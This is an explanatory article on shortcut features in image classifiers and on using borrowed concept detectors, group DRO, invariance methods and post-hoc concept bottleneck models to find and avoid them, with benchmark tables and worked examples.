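# Transferring concept detectors between tasks to find and avoid shortcut features

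## Shortcuts and concept detectors

A machine-learning classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, such as photographs with the name of the animal or chest X-rays with a diagnosis. It learns whatever patterns predict those labels, including patterns unrelated to the animal or the disease. A *shortcut*, or spurious feature, predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions where the classifier is used. A *core feature* predicts the label in every setting where the task is meant to be solved. Researchers often can't tell the two apart using a single dataset, so they bring in a *concept detector* from outside it. This is a function that takes an input, or a neural network's internal activations on that input, and returns a score for how strongly a named concept, such as grass, is present.

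### Cows on grass, camels on sand

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) opens with the field's stock example, a thought experiment in which most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert. A network trained on these photographs can reach a low error by separating green landscapes from beige ones, but it then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach. *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features* (Bao, Chang and Barzilay, 2021) adds a related task, telling sheep from antelope, in which the same two backgrounds again correlate with the labels. Someone who has used the cow and camel pictures (the *source task*) to work out how a network represents a grassy background can then apply the result to the sheep and antelope pictures (the *target task*).

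The example of the cow on the beach comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which tested a commercial image tagger on three pictures. The tagger labelled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but "cow" was not among its top five tags for either of two pictures of cows at the seaside. Three pictures are weak evidence, but the main experiment used tens of thousands, taken by motion-triggered wildlife cameras at 20 places in the American Southwest. A classifier for 15 kinds of animal got 19% of images wrong at the places where it had trained and 41% wrong at new ones. Cropping each picture to a box around the animal removed most of the background and cut these error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate at new places was still more than double. Backgrounds therefore matter, but light, viewpoint and the camera itself also change from place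 to place, and cropping doesn't remove those differences.

### What counts as a shortcut

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on held-out data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically from it. In their toy example, they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In every training picture, stars appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network scored well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between position and shape. The usual test on a random held-out portion of the dataset would not have exposed the problem, because those pictures have the same layout as the training pictures.

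Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, put the idea in terms of conditional independence. Split the input into a part c and a part s, and call the label y. Then c is the core feature and s the spurious one if both of these hold:

- in training, P(y | c, s) ≠ P(y | c)
- in use, P(y | c, s) = P(y | c)

In words, s adds information about the label to what c provides during training, but adds none once the model is in use. Suppose a collection of photos has as many cows as camels, with 95% of the cows on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. If an animal is so far from the camera that its outline fits either species equally well, grass behind it raises the probability of "cow" from 50% to 95%. In a new collection where backgrounds have nothing to do with species, the probability stays at 50%.

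Under this definition, s cannot be a shortcut if c fully determines the label, because s then adds no information even in training. Yet networks do rely on backgrounds in datasets where the animal is plainly visible. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) assumes that two inputs share the core feature's value if and only if they share a label, so the core feature fully determines the label. It defines one feature as a shortcut relative to another when a given model errs more towards it on pairs of inputs where the two features disagree. The paper also notes that the field has no unified definition. The conflict between these two definitions matters less in practice, because networks seldom extract complete information about the animal, so s can still add information. The conditional definition has the advantage of describing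 the data alone, so it needs no trained model.

Three other things are easy to mistake for a shortcut. One is a *confounder*, which in causal analysis means a common cause of two variables. Many machine-learning papers use the word for the shortcut itself, but the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recommends keeping it for its causal meaning. An animal's nature determines both where it lives and what people call it, so its nature is the confounder and the grass is the shortcut. A shortcut can also arise without a confounder. In an example by Arjovsky and colleagues, X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. A regression of Y on both puts a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1) on X₂, where σ² is the variance of the noise in Y. The weight is 0.91 when σ² is 10 and 0.95 when σ² is 20. Nearly all the prediction then depends on an effect of Y, and it fails when something else disturbs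 X₂. A regression on X₁ alone predicts less well in training, but its coefficient is always 1, so it still works when X₂ is disturbed.

Li and colleagues define a feature as *noise* if whether two inputs agree on it is uncorrelated with whether their labels agree. A network can memorise noise, such as specks of dust on particular photographs, but the resulting errors show up at once on held-out photographs from the same collection, whereas a shortcut still works on them.

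The *legitimate contextual cue* is the difficult case. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point out that the tidal range and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, so a statistician would call their correlation spurious, but either could be used to predict the other reliably for years. Similarly, grass might be a good cue for a camera fixed above one pasture. If the task were to sort animals by habitat, grass would be the core feature and the animal's shape the distraction. Bell and Wang reviewed 65 papers and found that very few relied on a causal definition. Researchers instead judged a correlation by whether it was relevant to the task, generalised, would be used by a human, or caused social harm, and these tests can give different results. The definition by conditions of use follows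 the generalisation test. Under this definition, even a detector that measures grass perfectly can't show whether grass is a shortcut, because that depends on where the model will be used, which someone has to know or decide.

### Environments, groups and the worst group

Evidence that a correlation is unreliable usually comes from comparing parts of the data. An *environment* is a part of the data, such as the scans from one hospital or the photographs from one country, in which the shortcut's correlation with the label is different than in other parts. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, 80% of the cows in one environment stand on green pasture and 90% in another. The correlation between cows and pasture is strong in both environments, but the difference suggests that it is unreliable. Bao and colleagues call a feature whose correlation with the label changes between environments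 an *unstable feature*.

Ordinary training, called *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), discards the clue. It pools all the examples and looks for the model parameters θ that minimize the average loss, where the loss measures how wrong a prediction is. If 85% of the pooled cows stand on grass, using the grass lowers the average loss, and the objective doesn't penalize it.

Average accuracy can hide poor results on part of the data, so researchers divide the data into *groups*, one for each combination of label and shortcut value. Two animals and two backgrounds make four groups. *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy. The standard test bed is the Waterbirds dataset, from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto scenes of water (ocean or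 lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl) from landbirds (all other birds). In the training set, 95% of each kind are on the matching background. The group sizes below come from *ExMap* (2024), a later paper on the same dataset. The last column shows the calculated score of a rule that answers "waterbird" for every water scene and "landbird" for every land scene.

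| Group | Training images | Share | Accuracy of the background-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 100% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 100% |
| All images | 4,795 | 100% | 95.0% |

A rule that classifies birds by background alone gets 95% on average but 0% in two of the four groups. A network trained with ERM by Sagawa and colleagues did better, reaching 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group, where random guessing would get 50%. The average alone would not reveal this weakness. Their test set splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds so that the rare groups are large enough to measure, and they then weight the average by each group's share of the training data.

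*Group DRO* (group distributionally robust optimization) minimizes the highest average loss among the groups. ERM minimizes the average loss over all examples, and a group with 56 images has little effect on that average. In practice, group DRO keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss during training, and scales each update by the weight of the example's group.

On its own, group DRO can achieve little. A large network can fit every training image perfectly, and then the loss is close to zero in all groups, so minimizing the largest group loss changes little. Sagawa and colleagues saw this most clearly on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces in which the label is blond or dark hair and the shortcut is gender. ERM and group DRO both scored 41.1% on the worst group. Group DRO did better once regularization was strong enough to keep the network from fitting the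 training set perfectly. With a heavy penalty on large weights, it rose to 86.7%, while ERM with the same kind of penalty fell to 37.8%. On Waterbirds, with both methods tuned, group DRO scored 91.4% on the worst group and ERM scored 63.7%. Average accuracy was 93.5% with group DRO, down from 97.0% with ERM. This drop is modest, and it matters less because a model can raise its average accuracy by guessing from the background.

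Group DRO requires a group label for every training image, so someone must have recorded the background as well as the bird. A detector could supply the background labels, and they may not have to be perfect. In a supplementary experiment on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues withheld gender and instead used whether the person wore lipstick, along with four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, below the 86.7% with the true attribute but about twice the 37.8% of ERM. One experiment on one dataset doesn't show how inaccurate a stand-in can be before the method fails, but the result is encouraging for using a detector borrowed from another task.

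### Linear probes and concept activation vectors

A neural network processes an input in layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called its *activations*. A *linear probe* is a linear classifier trained on those activations to predict a concept, without changing the network. The term goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which reported that linear classifiers separated the classes increasingly well in deeper layers. Probes also work on language models. *LPASS* (2025), a paper on finding security flaws in program code, describes the typical arrangement as one probe after each layer, predicting a simple property such as the number of lines of code.

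A *concept activation vector*, or CAV, is a direction in activation space that stands for a concept. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced it with a recipe that is still in use. For a grass detector it runs as follows:

1. Collect positive examples, which are pictures with grass, and negative examples, which can be random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations a(x) at one chosen layer.
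3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. Its boundary is a flat surface, the set of points where v · a + b = 0.
4. Take v, the vector perpendicular to that surface (its *normal*). This is the CAV, and it points towards the grass side.

For a new picture, v · a(x) + b is a score for grass, positive on one side of the boundary and negative on the other. The boundary rarely separates pictures with and without grass perfectly. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) report that these classifiers are usually 80 to 95% accurate, and show that a CAV can change its effect from layer to layer, mix in other concepts, or depend on where in the picture the concept appears.

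The first step, collecting examples of the concept, matters most for transferring a detector between tasks. The examples need not come from the network's training data. Kim and colleagues note that they can come from an independent dataset with the concept labelled, and some of their experiments used about 30 pictures from a search engine. They also used their vectors to rank pictures that had not been used to make them. Pinstripes ranked highest when they sorted images of stripes by similarity to a "CEO" vector, and women wearing neckties ranked highest when they sorted images of neckties by similarity to a "model women" vector. The vectors had clearly captured something that applied beyond their own examples, although the pinstripe result leaves open whether "CEO" is the right name for what that vector detects.

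### Two uses for a borrowed detector

A detector from another task can flag a feature that the model should *ignore*. For example, a grass detector can score every picture of a sheep or antelope. Splitting each animal's pictures into high and low scores then gives four groups for group DRO, without any background labels. Bao and colleagues similarly use the source task's environments to learn a representation of the features that were unstable there. They cluster the target task's examples by this representation and train the target classifier to do well on the cluster where it performs worst.

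A detector can also supply a feature that the model should *use*. A classifier trained on only a few dozen pictures of sheep and antelope may never learn that fleece helps tell them apart. A fleece detector trained on a larger collection of pictures could provide a fleece score directly as an input.

Flagging a concept as a shortcut and supplying it as a core feature involve the same arithmetic. Choosing between them requires a judgement about the target task, which the detector cannot provide. Flagging grass for a model that will only be used on one pasture loses some accuracy for no benefit. Supplying a bad detector is worse. If every picture of fleece used to train the detector showed a sheep in a meadow, its score for "fleece" is partly a score for grass, and the new model receives the shortcut labelled as a core feature.

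## Why one dataset may not reveal its shortcuts

Some training sets reveal which of their features are shortcuts, so a detector borrowed from another task is unnecessary. For others, no method can identify the shortcuts from the inputs and labels alone. The usual demonstration of this uses coloured digits.

### Digits or colours

Arjovsky and colleagues made Colored MNIST from MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. The label records whether the digit is low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9), but a random 25% of the labels are deliberately wrong. Every digit is red or green. The colour matches the label in 80% of the pictures in one training environment and 90% in the other, so in the pooled data colour predicts the label 85% of the time and shape only 75%. In the test pictures, colour matches the label just 10% of the time, so a network that has learned colour does much worse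 than guessing. In *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020) measured a test accuracy of 13.8% for ERM.

Bao and colleagues use this dataset to argue that a method needs outside information. Their argument has four steps:

1. Shape and colour both predict the label in the training data.
2. The method receives nothing except pictures and labels.
3. One user wants a model that goes by the digit, and another wants a model that goes by the colour.
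4. The method returns the same model to both users, so it fails one of them.

The third step is questionable because a user who wanted colours would normally label the pictures by colour, so the two users would have different data. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) fixes this with two ways of producing a dataset. In one, the shape determines the label with 25% noise, and the colour then follows the label as described above. In the other, the colour determines the label with 15% noise, and the shape then follows the label, matching it 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. The table shows the resulting shares of pictures when the two environments are the same size.

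| What matches the label | Shape is core, env. 1 | Shape is core, env. 2 | Colour is core, env. 1 | Colour is core, env. 2 | Pooled, in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 60.0% | 67.5% | 68.0% | 59.5% | 63.75% |
| Shape only | 15.0% | 7.5% | 12.0% | 10.5% | 11.25% |
| Colour only | 20.0% | 22.5% | 17.0% | 25.5% | 21.25% |
| Neither | 5.0% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 4.5% | 3.75% |

The pooled column is identical in both cases, so the pooled data do not show which feature is core. The separate environments do, because only the core feature matches the label equally often in both. When shape is core, it matches 75% of the time in each environment while colour's rate varies. When colour is core, it matches 85% of the time in each while shape's rate varies.

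Lin and colleagues then trained models on both datasets. Two of the methods they used work without being given environments: the one *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) proposes, and EIIL (environment inference for invariant learning), from Creager and colleagues. A third, invariant risk minimization, is given the environments and looks for features for which the same classifier is best in every environment. In the test pictures, the shortcut matches the label only 10% of the time.

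| Method | Receives environments | Test accuracy, shape is core | Test accuracy, colour is core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the core feature alone | No | 72.1% | 85.0% |
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimization | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Every method without environments does well on one dataset and badly on the other. Bao and colleagues expected both automatic methods to discard colour each time. Learning from Failure instead kept it each time, which still fails the user for whom colour is a shortcut.

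Lin and colleagues also prove a general result, defining core features as the direct causes of the label. For any such mixture of environments, another process generates exactly the same inputs and labels, but its core features include some of the original shortcuts. The theorem guarantees that this rival explanation exists, but it may be implausible. Someone who knows that people labelled the images by reading the digits can reject the colour explanation, but that knowledge isn't in the dataset.

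### When the data do contain the answer

Suppose instead that every label is correct and determined by shape, and that colour matches the label in only 95% of the pictures. Anyone who knows that the core feature determines the label can then rule colour out. Knowing this takes a little outside information, but it is a reasonable assumption for many datasets. The labels alone can't confirm that a feature is core, because a stamp that a clerk adds after the diagnosis would also match every label.

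Ordinary training can miss the answer even then. In Nam and colleagues' version of Colored MNIST, which differs from the one above, the digit defines the label and the colour agrees with it in 99% of the training pictures. Their network reached 50.3% accuracy on test pictures where colour and digit were unrelated, compared with 96.4% after training on unbiased pictures. The remaining 1% of the training pictures showed that colour does not define the label, but they had little influence on the average loss.

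More data can help in this situation. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. A rule costs L bits to write down, plus D extra bits for each label because its predictions are imperfect, so its total cost on N examples is L + N·D. A core feature that is complex but accurate has a high L and a low D. It beats the shortcut once

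N > (L_core − L_shortcut) / (D_shortcut − D_core).

If the core rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves 0.1 bit per label, it gives the shorter total description after 10,000 examples. Marty and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits with training sets of many sizes. The sizes at which the networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976 with the predicted sizes.

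The formula also shows why noisy labels are so damaging. With 25% of the labels wrong, colour predicts better than shape, so D_shortcut is the smaller of the two and extra data from the same source favours colour even more strongly. Creager and colleagues varied the noise and found, consistent with the formula, that ERM learned shape when the noise was low and colour when it was high.

A shortcut is hardest to detect when it has no exceptions in the dataset. *Discover and Cure* (Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a training set in which a bed appears with every cat. If no other picture contains a bed, then "has a bed" and "has a cat" are true of exactly the same pictures, and swapping one for the other in any rule would not change its accuracy on the dataset. Adding more pictures with the same pattern would not help to tell them apart.

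### Assumptions in place of outside information

Choosing the feature that separates the labels better is not a reliable way to identify the core feature. This rule fails on Colored MNIST, and *FiLoRA* (2026), a paper on controlling which features a model relies on, found it unreliable on other datasets too. By one measure, spurious features alone often separated the labels about as well as core features alone, and sometimes better. By a second measure, core features always separated the labels better, but only modestly.

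The better-known methods rely on assumptions about how a shortcut behaves while a network trains. Nam and colleagues assume that a harmful shortcut is easier to learn than the core feature, so a network learns it first. Their evidence comes from swapping the roles of colour and digit. When the task was to name the colour and the shortcut was the digit, which is harder to learn, the network scored 99.97% on the unbiased test, practically the same as after unbiased training.

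Learning from Failure trains two networks side by side. One uses a loss that gives more weight to examples it already gets right, which exaggerates its early preferences. The other weights each example by

W = loss₁ / (loss₁ + loss₂),

where loss₁ is the loss of the deliberately biased network on that example and loss₂ is its own. If these are 3 and 1, the weight is 0.75. If they are 0.1 and 0.9, it is 0.1. The second network thus concentrates on examples that the easy feature gets wrong. In the 99% version of Colored MNIST, this raised accuracy from 50.3% to 74.0%.

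The assumption breaks when the shortcut is the harder feature and the network learns it anyway. Marty and colleagues built such a case by adding watermarks to the digits, drawn from a different bank of random patterns in each environment. To exploit them, a network has to memorize many patterns, so with a moderate amount of data it relied on digit shape. With more data, it switched to the watermarks, which predicted the training labels better. A method that discards whatever is easy would discard the shape here. (The experiment varied the size of the dataset, not the length of training, so it doesn't contradict the observation that easy features come first within one training run.)

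In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) introduce GEORGE, a method that trains a network with ERM, clusters its features within each class, and then runs group DRO with the clusters as groups. One of their examples is a chest X-ray classifier that was much worse at recognizing collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. They have a good argument for expecting clusters. If the network's features had the same distribution in patients with and without a drain, it would do equally well on both, so a gap in accuracy implies that the features differ between the two groups. Over four image tasks, GEORGE cut the error rate on the worst subclass by 22% on average, while group DRO with the true subclass labels cut it by 51%.

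Part of this difference may come from the clustering. Standard algorithms often missed small clusters, which tend to be the ones that matter, and increasing the number of clusters produced some that matched no real subgroup. Sohoni and colleagues added an automatic procedure to address both problems. But even perfect clusters would not settle the dispute over Colored MNIST. If a network has learned colour, the pictures with each label split into red and green clusters, whichever feature is core. Group DRO then pushes the model away from colour for both users.

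EIIL starts from an ERM network too, but uses its predictions to invent environments. A representation Φ is invariant if, for every value h, the expected label is the same in both environments:

E[y | Φ(x) = h, e₁] = E[y | Φ(x) = h, e₂].

EIIL searches for the split of the training data on which the ERM network most violates this equation, then trains a new model to perform well on both parts. Suppose the network classifies pictures of cows and camels only by their background. The most extreme split puts cows on grass and camels on sand in one environment, and cows on sand and camels on grass in the other. Grass then indicates a cow in one environment and a camel in the other, so a model that must work in both has to ignore it. On Waterbirds, EIIL raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for group DRO, which was given the true groups.

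EIIL depends on the ERM network having learned the shortcut. If the network has learned the core feature instead, EIIL splits the data by that feature and trains the new model to ignore it. Creager and colleagues themselves found that when fewer than 10% of the Colored MNIST labels were wrong, ERM did well and EIIL did badly. Someone therefore has to know that the ERM network has learned the shortcut before using EIIL. Lin and colleagues attribute the problem to EIIL's freedom to assign each example to either environment using its label, which is enough to make even a core feature look unstable.

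*Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method that uses distances between examples to find exceptions to the shortcut, such as cows on sand. It assumes that the shortcut is stronger than the core feature in the network's activations, so these cows lie closer to the average camel than to the average cow. The method marks the exceptions, then averages the centre of the marked cows with the centre of the unmarked ones, so that grass and sand count equally in the new "cow" centre. It then learns a transformation that pulls all cows towards this centre, does the same for camels, and retrains the final classifier.

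A small model makes the assumption precise. Each input contains a core feature y, equal to +1 or −1, a shortcut of strength B that has the same sign as y with probability ρ, and noise. The exceptions lie closer to the wrong centre exactly when

(2ρ − 1)B² > 1.

B has to exceed only 1.05 if the shortcut agrees with the label 95% of the time, but 2.24, more than twice the strength of the core feature, if it agrees 60% of the time. The paper therefore lists weaker shortcuts as a limitation. On four standard image and text benchmarks, whose shortcuts are mostly strong, average worst-group accuracy rose from 61.2% with ERM to 82.0%.

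The paper calls its assumption task-independent and criticizes simplicity-based methods for failing when the Colored MNIST task changes from digits to colours. It tests this by swapping the roles of hair colour and gender on CelebA, and worst-group accuracy still rises from 90.6% to 92.4%. But that swap replaces the labels, so the method receives different data. On the pair of datasets from Lin and colleagues, it would receive the same data twice and, like every other method, would have to fail on one of them.

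### The comparison on CelebA

Bao and colleagues compared three of these methods in 2022 on CelebA faces. The task was to recognize blond hair, and the training set contained only faces without the attribute "young". For each of 38 other attributes, they divided faces into four groups by that attribute and hair colour. They measured accuracy on the worst group and on the average group, then averaged each measure over the 38 attributes.

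| Method | Mean worst-group accuracy | Mean average-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 61.0% | 85.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 42.5% | 62.0% |
| EIIL | 57.6% | 83.2% |
| GEORGE | 63.3% | 85.0% |

Only GEORGE beat ordinary training, and only slightly. Learning from Failure also did badly on the average group, so it didn't trade average accuracy for robustness. The two environments EIIL inferred differed by only 2 percentage points in their share of men, compared with zero for a random split.

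These results are for older methods and come from a paper promoting a rival method, and many of the 38 attributes may have little to do with hair colour. But Lin and colleagues found something similar in another CelebA test, where the task was to recognize smiles and gender was the shortcut. Worst-case test accuracy was 47.6% for ERM, 44.4% for Learning from Failure and 50.5% for EIIL. Invariant risk minimization, which was given environments based on the true gender labels, reached 75.0%.

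### What can come from outside

Environments are often the easiest outside information to get, because many datasets already record a date, a place or a hospital. Lin and colleagues give two conditions that such a record must meet, which they prove sufficient and, under slightly different technical assumptions, necessary for their own method. First, the record must add no information about the label once the core features are known. Second, for every shortcut, there must be some way of splitting the data by the record so that the shortcut's link with the label differs between the groups. In one of their experiments, models learned to classify land cover from satellite data outside Africa and were tested on African locations. Splitting by latitude and longitude gave 66.1% accuracy and splitting by climate gave 62.5%, compared with 58.3% for ERM. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy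 of the climate split to climate itself helping to predict land cover, which violates the first condition.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* that, for a linear model with Gaussian noise, no amount of data identifies the core features if the shortcut depends on the label in the same way in every environment. If this dependence differs between environments, and the differences cover every direction in which shortcuts can vary, the number of examples needed falls with the square of the difference, so doubling the difference cuts the data needed to a quarter. Data from a few contrasting hospitals can therefore be more useful than data from many similar ones.

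Zhou and colleagues also report better results on real benchmarks when the environments are more diverse, but these results are hard to interpret. On Waterbirds, for instance, the "diverse" version also had a weaker shortcut, and worst-group accuracy rose from 68% to 84% even for ERM, which ignores environments.

Their other theorem shows that in some datasets with sufficiently different environments, no fast algorithm can find the core feature, even though an exhaustive search would find it from a manageable number of examples. The theorem depends on their assumption about how hard a related search problem is. It is a worst-case result, and the paper lists common situations where fast methods work, such as when a shortcut's correlation with the label visibly changes between environments.

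Group labels, which group DRO needs for every training image, are more direct, but someone has to suspect a shortcut before recording it. Human judgement can also help with far less labour. After looking at a few pictures, a person can tell that a bed is not part of a cat, which no number of similar photographs could establish by themselves. Nam and colleagues describe their own assumption, that harmful shortcuts are easy to learn, as a form of human knowledge that takes little effort to obtain.

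A related task can supply environments that the target task lacks, and Bao and colleagues use these to learn what the target classifier should ignore. A *concept bank* instead provides example images or vectors for each concept in a collection. It can include pictures of beds without cats, so a detector trained on it can tell the two apart even if they always appear together in the target dataset.

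## Reusing features from one dataset as concept detectors on another

A concept bank saves labour only if its labels also work for pictures from a new task. The main method for reusing the labels this way is the *post-hoc concept bottleneck model*, which Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou introduced in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022). A *concept bottleneck model* scores named concepts and then predicts the label from those scores alone. The original version, from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), learns its concepts during training, so the training pictures need concept labels. The post-hoc version converts an existing network, and the concept labels can come from another dataset.

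### From example pictures to a prediction

The procedure starts like the recipe for a concept activation vector, then builds a new classifier on the scores:

1. Choose the concepts, for example by asking an expert what matters for the task.
2. For each concept, fit a vector c using 50 pictures that show it and 50 that don't, from a dataset with labels for that concept. The activations f(x), called an *embedding*, come from the target model's *backbone*, which is the network without its final classification layer. The linear classifier is a support vector machine, which puts its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side.
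3. Run each picture from the target task through the same backbone and compute its score for the concept, s = f(x) · c / ‖c‖².
4. Train a linear classifier to predict the target labels from the scores.

Only the labelled pictures move between datasets. The vectors belong to one network, so anyone who changes the backbone has to fit them again.

The last step minimizes the average loss plus a penalty on the classifier's weights w:

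(λ / N·K) · (α‖w‖₁ + (1 − α)‖w‖₂²),

where N is the number of concepts, K the number of classes and λ the strength of the penalty. Yuksekgonul and colleagues set α to 0.99, so nearly all the penalty falls on the sum of the absolute weights. This pushes many weights to exactly zero and leaves a shorter list for a person to read.

Suppose that a backbone reduces every picture to two numbers, the task is to tell sheep from antelope, and the concepts are fleece and grass. Among the fleece examples, the closest pair with and without fleece has embeddings (2, 2) and (1, 1), and all the others lie further from the boundary. The boundary then runs halfway between these two points, and under the usual scaling its normal is (1, 1). For grass, the closest pair is (1, 2) and (1, 1), which gives the vector (0, 2). A new picture from the target task has the embedding (3, 1), so its scores are

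- fleece: (3 × 1 + 1 × 1) / 2 = 2
- grass: (3 × 0 + 1 × 2) / 4 = 0.5

If the final classifier has learned the rule z = 1.2 × fleece + 0.4 × grass − 2, then z = 1.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.5 − 2 = 0.6. The probability of "sheep" is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.6)), or 65%. Fleece contributed 2.4 to z and grass contributed 0.2. Anyone who considers grass a shortcut can see its weight and set it to zero.

The example also shows two quirks of the formula. First, it leaves out the support vector machine's intercept, so a score of zero no longer marks the boundary. The fleece boundary is at 1.5, and the picture without fleece at (1, 1) has a fleece score of 1. The final classifier can correct for this with its own intercept, but someone who uses the score alone as a detector has to restore the threshold. Second, the two vectors aren't perpendicular, so adding the fleece vector to an embedding raises the fleece score by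 1 but also the grass score by 0.5. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the scores a projection onto the space that the concept vectors span, but the formula treats each vector separately, which gives the same result only when the vectors are perpendicular.

A bank may lack concepts that the task needs. The hybrid version of the model therefore adds a residual term, a second linear classifier that uses the whole embedding. It is trained last, with the concept part frozen, so it learns only to correct that part's errors. If the residual for the picture above is −0.3 times the first number in the embedding, it adds −0.9. The total falls to −0.3 and the probability of "sheep" to 43%, so the prediction changes to "antelope", and no named concept explains the change.

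### How much accuracy the borrowed concepts keep

For everyday pictures, Yuksekgonul and colleagues used 170 concepts from Broden, a collection of pictures with labels for objects such as dogs, settings such as snow, textures such as stripes, and image qualities such as blurriness. Broden has 63,305 pictures and 1,197 concepts, according to *LG-CAV* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024). Many of its pictures contain several concepts, so the positive examples for snow may also be examples of something else. When Huang and colleagues kept only pictures with a single labelled concept as positives, 17,746 pictures and 468 concepts remained.

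For skin lesions, Yuksekgonul and colleagues used eight concepts from Derm7pt, a dataset with labels for the visual patterns dermatologists look for. One is the blue-whitish veil, a hazy patch of colour that can indicate melanoma. The two target datasets, HAM10000 and ISIC, have no labels for these patterns.

| Target task | Measure | Concepts | Original model | Concepts only | With residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
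| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | Accuracy | 170 from Broden | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.871 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | Accuracy | 170 from Broden | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
| COCO-Stuff (20 objects in scenes) | Mean average precision | 170 from Broden | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.768 |
| CUB (200 bird species) | Accuracy | 112 from CUB itself | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| HAM10000 (malignant or benign) | AUROC | 8 from Derm7pt | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
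| ISIC (malignant or benign) | AUROC | 8 from Derm7pt | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

AUROC is the probability that a random malignant lesion gets a higher score than a random benign one, so guessing gives 0.5. Keeping an AUROC of 0.947 on HAM10000 with only eight numbers per picture is impressive. The weights also made medical sense. Blue-whitish veils, atypical pigment networks and irregular streaks counted towards malignancy, while regular streaks and typical pigment networks counted against it.

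On ISIC, AUROC dropped substantially, from 0.821 to 0.736, although Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe this result too as matching the original model. The test combined a backbone trained on HAM10000, concepts from Derm7pt, and a final classifier trained on 2,000 ISIC images. The eight concepts may omit something that matters more on ISIC, or their vectors may work less well on its images. The AUROC figures can't distinguish between these explanations. Other researchers have still adopted the arrangement, and *Tackling Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) also applies Derm7pt concepts to HAM10000 and ISIC.

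The largest loss, 18 percentage points, is on CIFAR-100. Yuksekgonul and colleagues suspect that 170 general concepts are too few to separate its 100 fine-grained classes. Consistent with this, *Concepts from Representations* (2026) found that average accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CUB rose with the number of concepts and nearly levelled off at 300, although 50 already gave reasonable results. Its concepts, which were extracted from image representations, gave better accuracy than lists from a language model or from WordNet, a database of English words.

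The residual recovers most of the loss on CIFAR-100, but the 16 points it adds come from a part of the model that has no named concepts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that it changed predictions mostly when the concept part's predictions were low-confidence and probably wrong. They also warn that the residual may dominate the model's predictions when the concept bank is inadequate. A shortcut missing from the bank could influence predictions through the residual without appearing in the list of concept weights.

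Of these datasets, only CUB allows a comparison with an ordinary concept bottleneck model, because its training pictures have concept labels. With the same frozen backbone, the ordinary model reached 0.629, slightly above the post-hoc model's 0.588, but it needed about 20 times as many concept labels to equal the post-hoc model. Training on concepts also gave better concept predictions in one comparison in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, where predicted and true concept values had an average correlation of 0.84 for a trained bottleneck and 0.72 for linear probes on an ordinary network.

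Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues (2024), in *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, repeated the experiments and broadly confirmed that the conversion preserves accuracy. But accuracy alone doesn't show that a score measures the concept it is named after. If a bank has as many linearly independent vectors as the embedding has dimensions, the scores preserve everything a linear classifier could use, whatever the vectors are named.

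### A related diagnosis as the source

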